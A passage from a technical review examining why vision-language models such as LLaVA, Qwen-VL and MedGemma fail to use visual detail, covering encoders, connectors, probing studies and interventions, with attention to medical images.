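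Adding patch vectors and their positions to CLIP raised its score on the same pairs from 1.9% to 22.3%, still below chance. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data didn't help. LLaVA-style models still outperformed CLIP after being converted into encoders that match images to captions, so their advantage doesn't depend on generating text. Part of it seems to come from letting the question influence how much weight each patch gets.

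Li and colleagues rewrote the questions about the CLIP-blind pairs as captions and compared the probabilities that LLaVA gave to "Yes". LLaVA scored 36.0% this way, while CLIP scored 14.0%. Tong and colleagues had used LLaVA-1.5's written answers, and it scored below 25%. Some information may therefore affect a model's probabilities without producing the right written answer.

Given these results, a probe on the summary vector could fail even when the patches contain the answer. Averaging the patch vectors can also hide a small detail. If a lung nodule changes only one of MedGemma's 256 vectors, averaging them reduces that change to 1/256 of its size. A low probe score is therefore weaker evidence that the information is missing than it seems.

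### Newer encoders and higher resolution

Tong and colleagues added DINOv2's features to LLaVA. When they took a weighted sum of these features and those from LLaVA's original encoder, giving DINOv2 more weight made the model better at visual details but worse at following instructions. Interleaving the two sets of features improved its handling of details without making it worse at following instructions.

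Other researchers have retrained CLIP itself. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trains CLIP's features to resemble DINOv2's. This raised the scores of three CLIP models by 2 to 3 points on a caption-matching version of the CLIP-blind test, in one case from 12.59% to 15.56%. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrains the encoder to suit an image generator that works from CLIP's vectors, which encourages the encoder to record the details needed to recreate a picture. On the same test, un²CLIP outperformed the original CLIP models and an earlier retraining method.

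Tong and colleagues compared encoders at different resolutions using the caption-matching test, which has 135 pairs, 15 for each type of difference. SigLIP is the method behind the encoders of Gemma 3 and MedGemma, and DFN is another CLIP-style model.

| Encoder | Resolution (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy | CLIP-blind pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 224 | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| CLIP | 336 | 76.6% | 20.0% |
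| SigLIP | 224 | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| SigLIP | 384 | 83.1% | 37.0% |
| DFN | 224 | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| DFN | 378 | 84.4% | 34.8% |

Higher resolution slightly improved recognition of ImageNet's categories but didn't help with the pairs. The choice of model made more difference than its size. An encoder with 5 billion parameters scored 33.3%, lower than SigLIP, which has under 1 billion. However, the researchers had selected the pairs to fool a CLIP encoder, so the test favours encoders that don't share CLIP's weaknesses.

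The pairs also differ in ways that are visible in a small picture. Resolution matters more when shrinking an image removes the relevant detail. In an X-ray, a 6-millimetre lung nodule spans 12 or 13 pixels at MedGemma's resolution of 896 pixels, about 5 at the 336 pixels of the CLIP model in the CVPR study, and 3 at 224. Higher resolution can help the encoder record the nodule, but only if the encoder has had suitable training.

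### When the language model fills in the gaps

A language model can make up for some weaknesses in the visual features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied how LLaVA-style models identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of fur is hard to identify on its own, so the model has to combine it with information from the rest of the picture.

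The researchers took the vector for each patch inside the language model and converted it into a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary. Their score depends on the position of the correct word:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a rank of 8 gives a score of about 0.80, roughly the average for the three main models. A further experiment blocked the exchange of information between the part and the rest of the image in the encoder, the language model, or both. Blocking it in the language model alone made little difference, so most of this exchange normally happens in the encoder. Blocking it in both made scores collapse. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered most of the loss, and smaller models recovered less.

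LLaVA 13B recovered almost fully when Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers. It did worse with the last 12 blocked, and worse still with the last 18. They attribute the remaining loss to the first 6 layers, which they believe extract basic visual features that a language model can't reconstruct. But blocking those layers as well made almost no further difference, which suggests that the loss came from the middle layers instead.

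A language model can compensate in this way only if it can combine information still present in other patches, as it could for the cat in the experiment. If no patch vector records a faint shadow on an X-ray, the model can only guess from the question and from how common each disease is. The experiment also used familiar subjects that filled at least a fifth of the picture, so it doesn't show how much a language model can recover from a small or unfamiliar abnormality.

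## What the connector preserves

A mapping failure could arise because the connector discards the detail that matters, or because the language model can't use the detail in the form the connector passes on. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these two causes, but other researchers have tested the connector by comparing the vectors that enter it with those that leave it.

A connector receives only the encoder's output, so it can keep, discard or rearrange information about the image but can't add any. Any visual detail in a later layer of the model must therefore have passed through the connector.

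### Three connector designs

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues compared three open models with very different connectors. In their tests, each model's encoder produced 576 vectors per image.

| Model | Connector size | Vectors in | Vectors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21 million parameters | 576, each with 1,024 numbers | 576, each with 4,096 numbers |
| Idefics2 | 743 million | 576, each with 1,152 | 64, each with 4,096 |
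| Qwen2.5-VL | 45 million | 576, each with 1,280 | 144, each with 3,584 |

LLaVA's connector is a two-layer network that converts each patch vector separately. Qwen2.5-VL's connector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and uses a two-layer network to convert them into one vector. Idefics2's connector uses attention, a calculation that weights and combines information from all the patches, to produce a fixed set of 64 vectors.

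LLaVA's connector outputs four times as many numbers as it takes in, so it doesn't have to lose any information. Qwen2.5-VL's connector outputs 70% as many numbers as it takes in, and Idefics2's outputs 40%. These two have to compress the input, but this need not remove anything useful, because neighbouring patches often contain much of the same information.

The figure of 144 applies to an image of 336 × 336 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the general rule for Qwen2.5-VL as height × width ÷ (14 × 14 × 4). An X-ray of 896 × 896 pixels would produce 1,024 vectors, compared with MedGemma's 256. Each would cover a square of 28 × 28 pixels, and a 6-millimetre nodule would fill about 16% of it instead of 4%.

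### Do similar images stay similar?

Li and colleagues first measured whether the connector changes which images resemble each other. They averaged each image's vectors, then listed its *k* nearest neighbours among the other images, once with the vectors from before the connector and once with those from after it. The overlap ratio for image *x* is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

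$$R(x, k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x, k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x, k)|}{k}$$

Suppose *k* is 3 and the nearest neighbours of a photograph are images A, B and C before the connector and A, C and D after it. Two of the three are the same, so the ratio is 2/3, or 0.67.

For LLaVA and Idefics2, about 40% to 60% of the neighbours changed. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90%, which looks like severe damage. To check, Li and colleagues used the vectors to search a collection of bird photographs for other pictures of the same species. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the nearest image was the right species, and the percentage in which at least one of the nearest five was.

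| Model | Nearest, before | Nearest, after | Top five, before | Top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 8.34 | 6.16 | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 13.10 | 10.87 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.23 | 10.65 | 11.74 | 26.44 |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the neighbours most, yet it made the search more than twice as accurate. It can't have added information about the birds, so it must have rearranged it so that distance depended more on species. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because Qwen2.5-VL's encoder continued to train as part of the whole model, while LLaVA's stayed frozen.

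A connector can change an image's nearest neighbour without losing information. Suppose image A is at (0, 0), B is at (1, 0) and C is at (0, 2), so B is A's nearest neighbour. If the connector multiplies the first coordinate by 10, B moves to (10, 0) and C becomes the nearest. Dividing that coordinate by 10 restores the original positions.

The same reasoning weakens the case against the other two connectors. LLaVA's top-five score fell by about a fifth (Li and colleagues report 41.4% in their text, which doesn't match their table). But this search also relies on raw distances, and a language model can learn to give some numbers more weight than others.

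### Rebuilding the original patches

Li and colleagues' other test comes closer to measuring lost information. They trained a second network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. The error for each patch is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed vectors. If the network can't reconstruct a patch's vector, the connector may have discarded information about that patch.

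To see whether such losses matter, they used photographs taken by blind people, with questions about them and outlines of the regions containing the answers. LLaVA tended to be less accurate when patches in the outlined region had high errors, but not when the high errors were elsewhere. Idefics2 tended to be less accurate when there were high errors anywhere in the image. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and some of the patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest errors.

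This link doesn't establish that the connector caused the mistakes, because small or blurred text could be hard both for the reconstruction network to rebuild and for the language model to read. The link is also weak, at least for captions, where Li and colleagues give exact figures. The rank correlation between an image's reconstruction error and the quality of its caption was about −0.1 for LLaVA and −0.2 for Idefics2.

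Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link, and its reconstruction network may have failed to learn. The network's average error was 1.069 on all five datasets for which Li and colleagues report one, compared with around 0.1 for LLaVA. They rescaled the vectors using the mean and standard deviation of the data, so a network that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

The type of reconstruction network also affects the result. Li and colleagues used a simple three-layer network for LLaVA and transformers, the kind of network that language models use, for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the reconstruction error was more than four times as high, although the connector was the same. The test therefore can't rank the three connectors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the connector's losses from the limits of their reconstruction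 networks.

### Training the connector on specialised images

If a connector discards what distinguishes one skin disease from another, training it on labelled skin images should teach it to keep more. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on four datasets:

- Agriculture has 2,598 photographs of leaf diseases.
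- Textures has 5,640 images in 47 categories, such as "wrinkled" and "honeycombed".
- Dermatology has 19,561 images of 23 types of skin disease.
- Humanitarian has 10,461 social media pictures from disasters, in four categories.

They fine-tuned either the connector alone (about 20 million parameters) or the connector and the language model together (about 7 billion). They then trained a small multi-layer network, called a probe, to classify the images from the average of the connector's output vectors. The table shows macro F1 scores, which weight every category equally.

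| Dataset | Measured on | Original | Connector tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Model's answers | 0.106 | 0.222 | 0.598 |
| | Probe | 0.570 | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| Textures | Model's answers | 0.188 | 0.451 | 0.745 |
| | Probe | 0.640 | 0.474 | 0.621 |
| Dermatology | Model's answers | 0.066 | 0.293 | 0.495 |
| | Probe | 0.311 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| Humanitarian | Model's answers | 0.517 | 0.623 | 0.795 |
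| | Probe | 0.750 | 0.603 | 0.724 |

Fine-tuning only the connector improved the model on every dataset, but the probe's score fell by 20% to 30%. The connector's output had therefore not become richer in the features that distinguish the categories. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies those features, even when its parameters are frozen.

The original model's results are the most relevant to the CVPR study. On leaf diseases, LLaVA scored 0.106, while the probe scored 0.570 from the same vectors. Much of the useful information had passed through the connector without reaching the answer. As with the CVPR study's probes, part of this gap exists because the probe received labelled examples that the model didn't.

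The fall in the probe's scores is harder to interpret. After both parts were tuned, the model outscored the probe on all four datasets, with almost twice its score on skin diseases, so the connector's output must contain more than the probe could extract. The probe received only the average of the connector's 576 vectors, while the language model received all of them. Fine-tuning may therefore have moved information into patterns that averaging hides.

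The connector also contributes more than Verma and colleagues' conclusion suggests. When the language model was frozen, all of the improvement came from changes to the connector. It may have learned to present existing information in a form the language model could already use, which would mean mapping failure is partly a problem of form. It may also have learned something less interesting, such as how to prompt the language model to reply with only a category name.

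Later studies differ on how well training the connector alone works. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) trained only the connector and got strong results on three-dimensional objects, compared both with existing models and with versions in which they also trained the language model. This also left the language model's other abilities intact. In Verma and colleagues' tests, however, tuning both the connector and the language model worked much better.

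*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examines the earlier stage, in which a new connector learns from captioned images. Training on 10–20% of the 558,000 image–caption pairs gave most of the benefit. The paper infers that the connector learns a rough alignment, which places visual vectors where the language model can begin to use them, rather than detailed links between visual content and words. But the models then trained on a further 665,000 examples, which could have made up for a poorly trained connector.

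### What the language model receives

Several 2026 studies examine the connector's output directly. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for words that match individual visual vectors. They ran about 3 million captions through a language model and stored the vectors it computed for words in context, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". They found the five stored vectors closest to each visual vector, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the image.

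Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of visual vectors had a fitting word. The figure was only 32% when the vectors were compared with the language model's input vocabulary, as in some earlier work. Most vectors were already interpretable as they entered the language model, even when the connector was a single matrix multiplication. They most resembled word vectors from the language model's middle layers, which reflect a word's meaning in its sentence.

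Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that about 60% of the visual vectors carry information specific to the image. Most of the rest are what they call dead tokens, which are nearly the same for every picture. Removing the dead tokens raised LLaVA's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other visual vectors lowered it to 50.1. The dead tokens form in the late layers of CLIP's encoder, so the connector doesn't create them.

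Fan and colleagues also found that only about 2% of the vectors from inside an object's outline matched the object's name at the language model's input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. This is compatible with the 68% in *LatentLens*, because Fan and colleagues required the exact label and compared the vectors with the input vocabulary. A vector for part of a bus might match "window" or "yellow" and so fail their test.

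Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that a matching word doesn't prove that the model uses the information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of use for one kind of detail, the order of objects in a picture. The experiment replaced the vectors for each coloured square with vectors from an image of that square alone in the centre, and took the background vectors from an empty image. This kept the colours but removed the order, and accuracy fell substantially.

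Connectors seem to lose some details. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered street scenes that differ in one respect, such as the number of pedestrians or the direction a bicycle faces. They trained linear probes throughout six small models. In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, probes for counting did slightly worse after the connector, then recovered inside the language model, so the information must have survived in a form that the probe at the connector couldn't read. Only InternVL3.5's connector was a strong bottleneck for the direction an object faces.

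Some newer models have several connectors, so a test of one may miss information that passes through another. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, gave different versions of a photograph to the language model's input and to its deeper layers. Two Qwen3-VL models changed 65% to 74% of their answers about an object's colour when only the input received a version with that object recoloured, and none when only the deeper layers received it. DeepStack, an earlier model with a similar design, changed 5% of its answers when only the input received the recoloured version and 63% when only the deeper layers did.

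### Evidence from medical images

Most of these tests use everyday or rendered scenes and count a vector that matches "building" as a success. A connector could preserve buildings and still lose the faint line that marks a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT, detected almost no cases of pneumothorax. But linear probes inside their language models detected it with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, where chance is 0.5, so at least part of the signal had passed through the connector.

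The strongest evidence that the connector loses information about specialised images comes from Verma and colleagues' appendix. On skin diseases, a classifier trained on CLIP's features scored 0.605, compared with 0.311 for one trained on the original connector's output. For leaf diseases the scores were 0.699 and 0.570, and for disaster pictures they were almost equal. But the first classifier used a single CLIP vector for the whole image, while the second used an average of the converted patch vectors, so the connector may not explain the gap.

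Zhu and colleagues' probes allow a fairer comparison, and the probes' accuracy hardly changed across the connector, although the study still lists connector loss as a failure mode. Together with the pneumothorax result, this makes it unlikely that models fail on medical images mainly because the connector loses information, at least for the kinds of model tested. Verma and colleagues did improve performance by tuning the connector, so it remains possible that the information reaches the language model in a form it hasn't learned to use.

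The case is less certain for small abnormalities and for connectors that compress heavily. Zhu and colleagues' datasets contain questions about a whole image, such as whether a child has pneumonia, which often affects a large area of the lung. A 6-millimetre nodule could be lost when a connector like Idefics2's reduces 576 vectors to 64, and a probe that averages the vectors might miss it both before and after the connector. None of these tests used molecular drawings, where losing a single bond would change the answer.

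## How the language model uses visual information

A visual detail that passes through the connector still has to affect the words of the answer. In most current models, the image vectors come before the question, and each vector can take in information only from earlier vectors, so the question can't change how the model represents the image. Attention has to move the relevant information from the image vectors into the question and answer vectors as they pass through the language model's layers. If this step fails, a detail can be readable in the image vectors but missing from the answer.

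### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision encoders with complete models on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. In one task, low-level matching, the model sees a photograph with a marked point. A second photograph shows the same scene in different light or from another angle, and the model has to say which of four points, labelled A to D, matches the marked one.

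The researchers used four models that share a language model, Vicuna, but have different encoders. Training had changed only the connectors, so each encoder was identical to the original. To test an encoder alone, they compared its vector for the marked point with its vectors for the four options and chose the most similar. Unlike the probes in the CVPR study, this comparison needs no labelled examples. Of the six tasks, only depth (judging which of two objects is closer) required a trained component.

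The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four encoders.

| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Depth | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Art style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
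| Finding the different object | 25–33 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

The full vision-language models did little better with the images than without them. When matching parts by function, they scored below chance either way, probably because they favoured answer letters that were seldom correct. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model.

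The comparison favours the encoders in one respect, because their test used the exact location of each point, while the models had to find small labels in the pictures. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from failing to find the labels. The encoders did not always score well either. SigLIP scored 24.8% on matching parts by function, so this test gives no sign that its features contained the answer.

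### Where the information stops

Fu and colleagues repeated the vector comparison at each layer of the connector and the language model. Accuracy remained mostly stable, with some drops in the last layer. The relevant detail was therefore still readable in the image vectors deep inside the language model.

They then tested whether a better prompt would help. They added one, five or ten vectors to the prompt and trained only those vectors on 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy barely improved. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) found large gains on other tasks from a similar method, which trains vectors placed after the image and so can't alter the visual features. How much such tuning helps seems to depend on the task or the model.

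Fu and colleagues separately fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples per task, training 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model generally helped most, and it also reduced the model's bias towards certain answer letters. The bias score is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chose each letter and how often that letter was correct. A model that always answers "A" when the four letters are equally common scores 0.75, and an unbiased model scores 0. On the task of matching parts by function, the score fell from 0.521 to 0.190 after fine-tuning the language model and to 0.391 after fine-tuning the connector.

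These gains show where extra training works best, but the original fault may lie elsewhere. After its extra training, the language model also attended more to the marked points, so it may have learned to find the labels as well as to compare what was under them.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) used trained probes in *Response Wide Shut?* to find where visual information is lost. On photographs of dog breeds, a linear probe scored 91.9% on the features from LLaVA-1.5's encoder and 88.7% after the connector. A probe on the language model's output scored 25.9%, and the written answers scored 19.9%. The corresponding scores for bird species were 92.2%, 87.3%, 34.1% and 34.6%. The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the probes weren't simply learning the task from their training data.

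Chandhok and colleagues got the low score by averaging the vectors that the language model outputs, whereas Fu and colleagues found that the features stay readable in the vectors at the image's positions. These results seem to conflict, but both make sense if the breed stays readable in the image vectors and little of that information reaches the vectors that produce the answer.

Chandhok and colleagues found the reverse on questions about whether one object is above, below or beside another, where the models' written answers were more accurate than probes on the encoder. They take this as evidence that the encoders are weak. But their probes average the patch vectors, which can obscure where objects are.

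*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines the information that attention passes from an image to later words. In each layer, every image vector produces a "key", which determines how much attention the vector receives, and a "value", the content that later words take from it. The researchers used these values directly to answer questions and compared the results with LLaVA-OneVision's written answers.

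On questions about which of two pictures matches the style of a third, the answer from the values was right and the model's answer was wrong 33.3% of the time. Some of these correct answers would be expected by chance, because the model got 46.2% of the questions wrong and random guessing would be right on half of those, or 23.1% of all questions. On questions about matching parts of similar objects, the answer from the values was right and the model's was wrong only 7.5% of the time.

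Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the visual features themselves. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder started as SigLIP and continued to train as part of the whole model. The original SigLIP did better than the retrained encoder's output after the connector on all six of their tests of visual detail. The best values inside the language model beat the original SigLIP on only three.

### Objects with and without names

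*VLMs Need Words*, by Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposes a reason why language models leave visual information unused. It suggests that when a model can name what the images show, it compares the names instead of the images. When it has no name for something, it would try to use a vague or invented description in the same way.

They tested this with the same kind of matching task, using three types of image:

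- In photographs of objects, some points have common names, such as a bicycle's pedal. Others don't, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem.
- In drawings, some shapes are familiar, such as stars and circles. Others are squiggles that a program made by drawing a smooth curve through random points.
- In portraits, some faces belong to celebrities the model can identify, and others are computer-generated strangers.

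The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The researchers also compared the internal features without using the written answer. For the set of vectors *R* around the marked point and the set *O* around an option, they calculated:

$$\text{score}(R, O) = \sum_{r \in R} \max_{o \in O} \text{sim}(r, o)$$

This matches each vector in *R* with the most similar vector in *O* and adds up the similarities. The option with the highest total is the answer. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent, where chance is 25%.

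| What the model matches | Direct answer | Step by step | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points on objects | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points on objects | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Invented shapes | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Strangers' faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The invented shapes provide the clearest evidence. The internal features identified the right shape 86.1% of the time, 29 percentage points above the direct answers, and reasoning made the answers much worse. In one example, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" structure, then chose the wrong option because that option seemed to have one too. By contrast, the same model correctly matched an aircraft's nose cone between two photographs.

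The results for object points are less clear-cut, because the unnamed points were also harder to match using the internal features. Even so, the accuracy gap between the features and the better of the two written answers was 13.7 percentage points for unnamed points and only 3.3 for named ones. For faces, the two gaps were almost equal, at 8.4 and 7.6 percentage points, so names explain little of this model's difficulty with strangers. The reported accuracy for the features comes from whichever layer did best, which slightly inflates it.

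### Words that appear inside the model

To look for names inside the model, Shahgir and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. At its last layer, a language model multiplies a vector by an output matrix *W* to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector *h* from an earlier layer ℓ:

$$\text{token scores at layer } \ell = W h_\ell$$

For a patch from a drawing of a star, the top-scoring token in Gemma 3 12B was unrelated to the image until about layer 30. Words such as "triangle" and "pointed" then appeared, followed by "star" around layer 34 and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. A patch from an invented shape produced "legs".

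The researchers used the Jaccard distance to measure how different the words for two shapes were. This distance is 1 minus the share of words that appear in both sets. If one shape produces "polygon" and "star" and another produces "polygon" and "circle", they share one word out of three, so the distance is 2/3. Familiar shapes and faces had larger average distances than unfamiliar ones, which fits the idea that the model can tell the familiar ones apart by name.

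This doesn't prove that the model uses those words to answer. Shapes that are easy to tell apart could produce both more distinct words and better answers. The logit lens also misses information in earlier layers, where the method in *LatentLens* found fitting words for many more visual vectors.

### Teaching names or teaching comparison

Shahgir and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training two models to name ten squiggles, using single images and questions such as "What is this shape called?" The names were words for ordinary objects such as "brick", people's names such as "John", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". They then tested the models on the original matching task, which uses two images.

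| Model | Before training | Random strings | People's names | Object names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

Even meaningless names helped, and the trained Qwen model used them in its reasoning, for example by matching one "brick" to another. But the training also improved the model's internal features, so part of the gain may come from practice with the squiggles rather than from having names for them. A control model trained on the same squiggles without learning separate names would help distinguish these effects.

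Training on the matching task itself, without any names, gave higher accuracy than training with object names. After training on 1,000 pairs of images, Qwen3-VL-2B correctly matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.0% of simple mazes, which it had never trained on. Accuracy fell to 61.4% on the most complex squiggles. The words inside the model were nevertheless less distinct than after training with object names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to compare shapes directly.

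Training on squiggles also improved results on photographs, but more for named points (from 36.6% to 52.3%) than for unnamed ones (from 32.4% to 38.1%). If the model had learned only to compare visual details, results for unnamed points should have improved at least as much. Some of the improvement may instead come from learning how the task works, including how to find the labelled options.

### Text that a model can copy but not use

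Printed text provides a cleaner test, because a model can show that it has read the text by copying it out. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, turned the passages needed to answer a set of questions into images. A question counted as recognised if the correct answer appeared word for word when the model transcribed the image. Shi then compared two accuracies on the recognised questions:

$$\text{read–use gap} = \text{accuracy from the model's own transcript} - \text{accuracy from the image}$$

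When the characters were 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the answer for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it scored 66.4% when answering from a transcript it had written separately and 55.7% when answering from the image, a gap of 10.7 points. Larger models in the same family recognised more text, but their gaps were no smaller. Enlarging the characters to 24 pixels reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's gap to 3.8 points.

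Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps, apparently because they quote the text in their reasoning. When Shi made two such models skip their reasoning, their gaps rose to 11.2 and 13.1 points. When Shi instead supplied the correct answer as their reasoning, the two models adopted it 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 23% and 37% for a wrong name from the same passage. They could therefore often recognise the right answer once it was in words, even if they hadn't produced it themselves.

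The newest models do better. GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none. Each answered only 90 questions, so GPT-6.1's gap is about three questions.

Shi's analysis of the layers complicates the account in *VLMs Need Words*. Blocking attention layer by layer showed that Qwen3-VL-8B's answer draws on the image between layers 14 and 30 of 36. But the logit lens could read the printed words only from layer 24, and Shi estimates that 81% of the information the answer takes from the image has already been transferred by the time those words are clear. At least for text, the words that the logit lens reveals mostly appear too late to help with a direct answer. They can still help if the model writes them out in its reasoning before answering.

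### When expectations override the image

A language model may also be strongly biased towards an answer before it uses the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutral, such as how many legs the animal has.

Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered versions. The 17.05% average includes optical illusions, where always giving the textbook answer would score about 50%. Without them, it falls to 11.4%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

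A linear probe on vision encoder features scored 95.26% on the leg-counting images, so a vision encoder can capture the extra leg. Like other probe results, this applies directly only to open models.

Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the normal version fell to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues infer that familiar surroundings prompt the usual answer, but removing the background also simplifies the picture, which might itself make counting easier. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. This is better evidence that expectations affect the answers, because the name doesn't make counting harder.

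On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then fell as they reasoned further. Instructions to double-check the answer or to rely only on the image made little difference. The newer models GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed the same bias. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also found that many models kept their original answer to a classic illusion after the image was changed so that the opposite answer was correct.

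This bias differs from answering without an image, because the models had to recognise a chicken in the picture before they could answer that it had two legs. Their mistake was to infer the number of legs from the type of animal instead of from the legs shown.

### Can the model use what a probe can read?

A probe may extract information that the language model can't use. Suppose the number of objects in a picture affects a vector only along a direction that later layers don't use. A probe trained on labelled examples could still find that direction and predict the number correctly.

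*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy et al., 2026) trained one set of probes to predict the true number of objects and another to predict the number the model would give. Most types of probe could predict both from the same vectors, but the two sets generally relied on different directions. This fits the idea that the true count is present but only weakly connected to the answer. However, each probe was trained on fewer than 1,000 images, and many different directions can fit so few examples about equally well.

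They then changed the vector *h* during the calculation, to see whether the probe's directions affect the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \text{RMS}(h) \cdot \frac{w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{given}}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{given}} \rVert}$$

Here *w*_true and *w*_given are the probe's weights for the correct number and for the number the model gave. RMS(*h*) is the typical size of the entries in *h*, and α sets the strength of the push. This push raised accuracy, while a push in a random direction lowered it.

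The experiment shows that the model's later layers respond to the probe's directions, but not that the model already had the right count, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction. The comparison with random directions also favours the probe's directions. When the model's answer is already right, the two sets of weights are the same, so there is no direction to push in, whereas a random push can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

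Other interventions don't depend on knowing the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that the deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of an image even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting those parts raised accuracy for LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. At least some of the unused information was therefore in a form these models could use.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many errors involve visual information that the model encodes but does not use. The models answered questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. A probe found evidence of both the object and the correct attribute in the image vectors for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

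Because the probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower limit from versions of the images with weaker evidence, for example after blurring the object:

$$\text{share of errors with unused evidence} \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the original})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the weakened version})}$$

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the original images. The reported limit of 77.5% implies that it found nothing in about 69% of the weakened versions, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. The limit for Qwen is 61.0%. The formula assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when it is only weaker. If blurring causes the probe to find nothing more often than true absence does, the limits are too high.

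Veikherman and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. The intervention requires the object's location, so some of these errors may have come from the model attending to the wrong part of the image.

### Medical images and molecules

None of these experiments used medical images or molecular drawings. The squiggles are clear outlines that the encoders captured well, while an early tumour may differ only slightly from healthy tissue. The share of errors due to information the language model didn't use could therefore be much lower in medicine than the 61% to 84% found for everyday photographs.

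The medical probes described earlier suggest a mixture of causes. Probes inside two models could partly detect the collapsed lungs that the models almost always missed, so the models were failing to use some information. But the probes' AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 66% to 68% on a balanced sample, by the same conversion as for the molecular specialist. A model that used everything the probes could read would therefore still make many errors.

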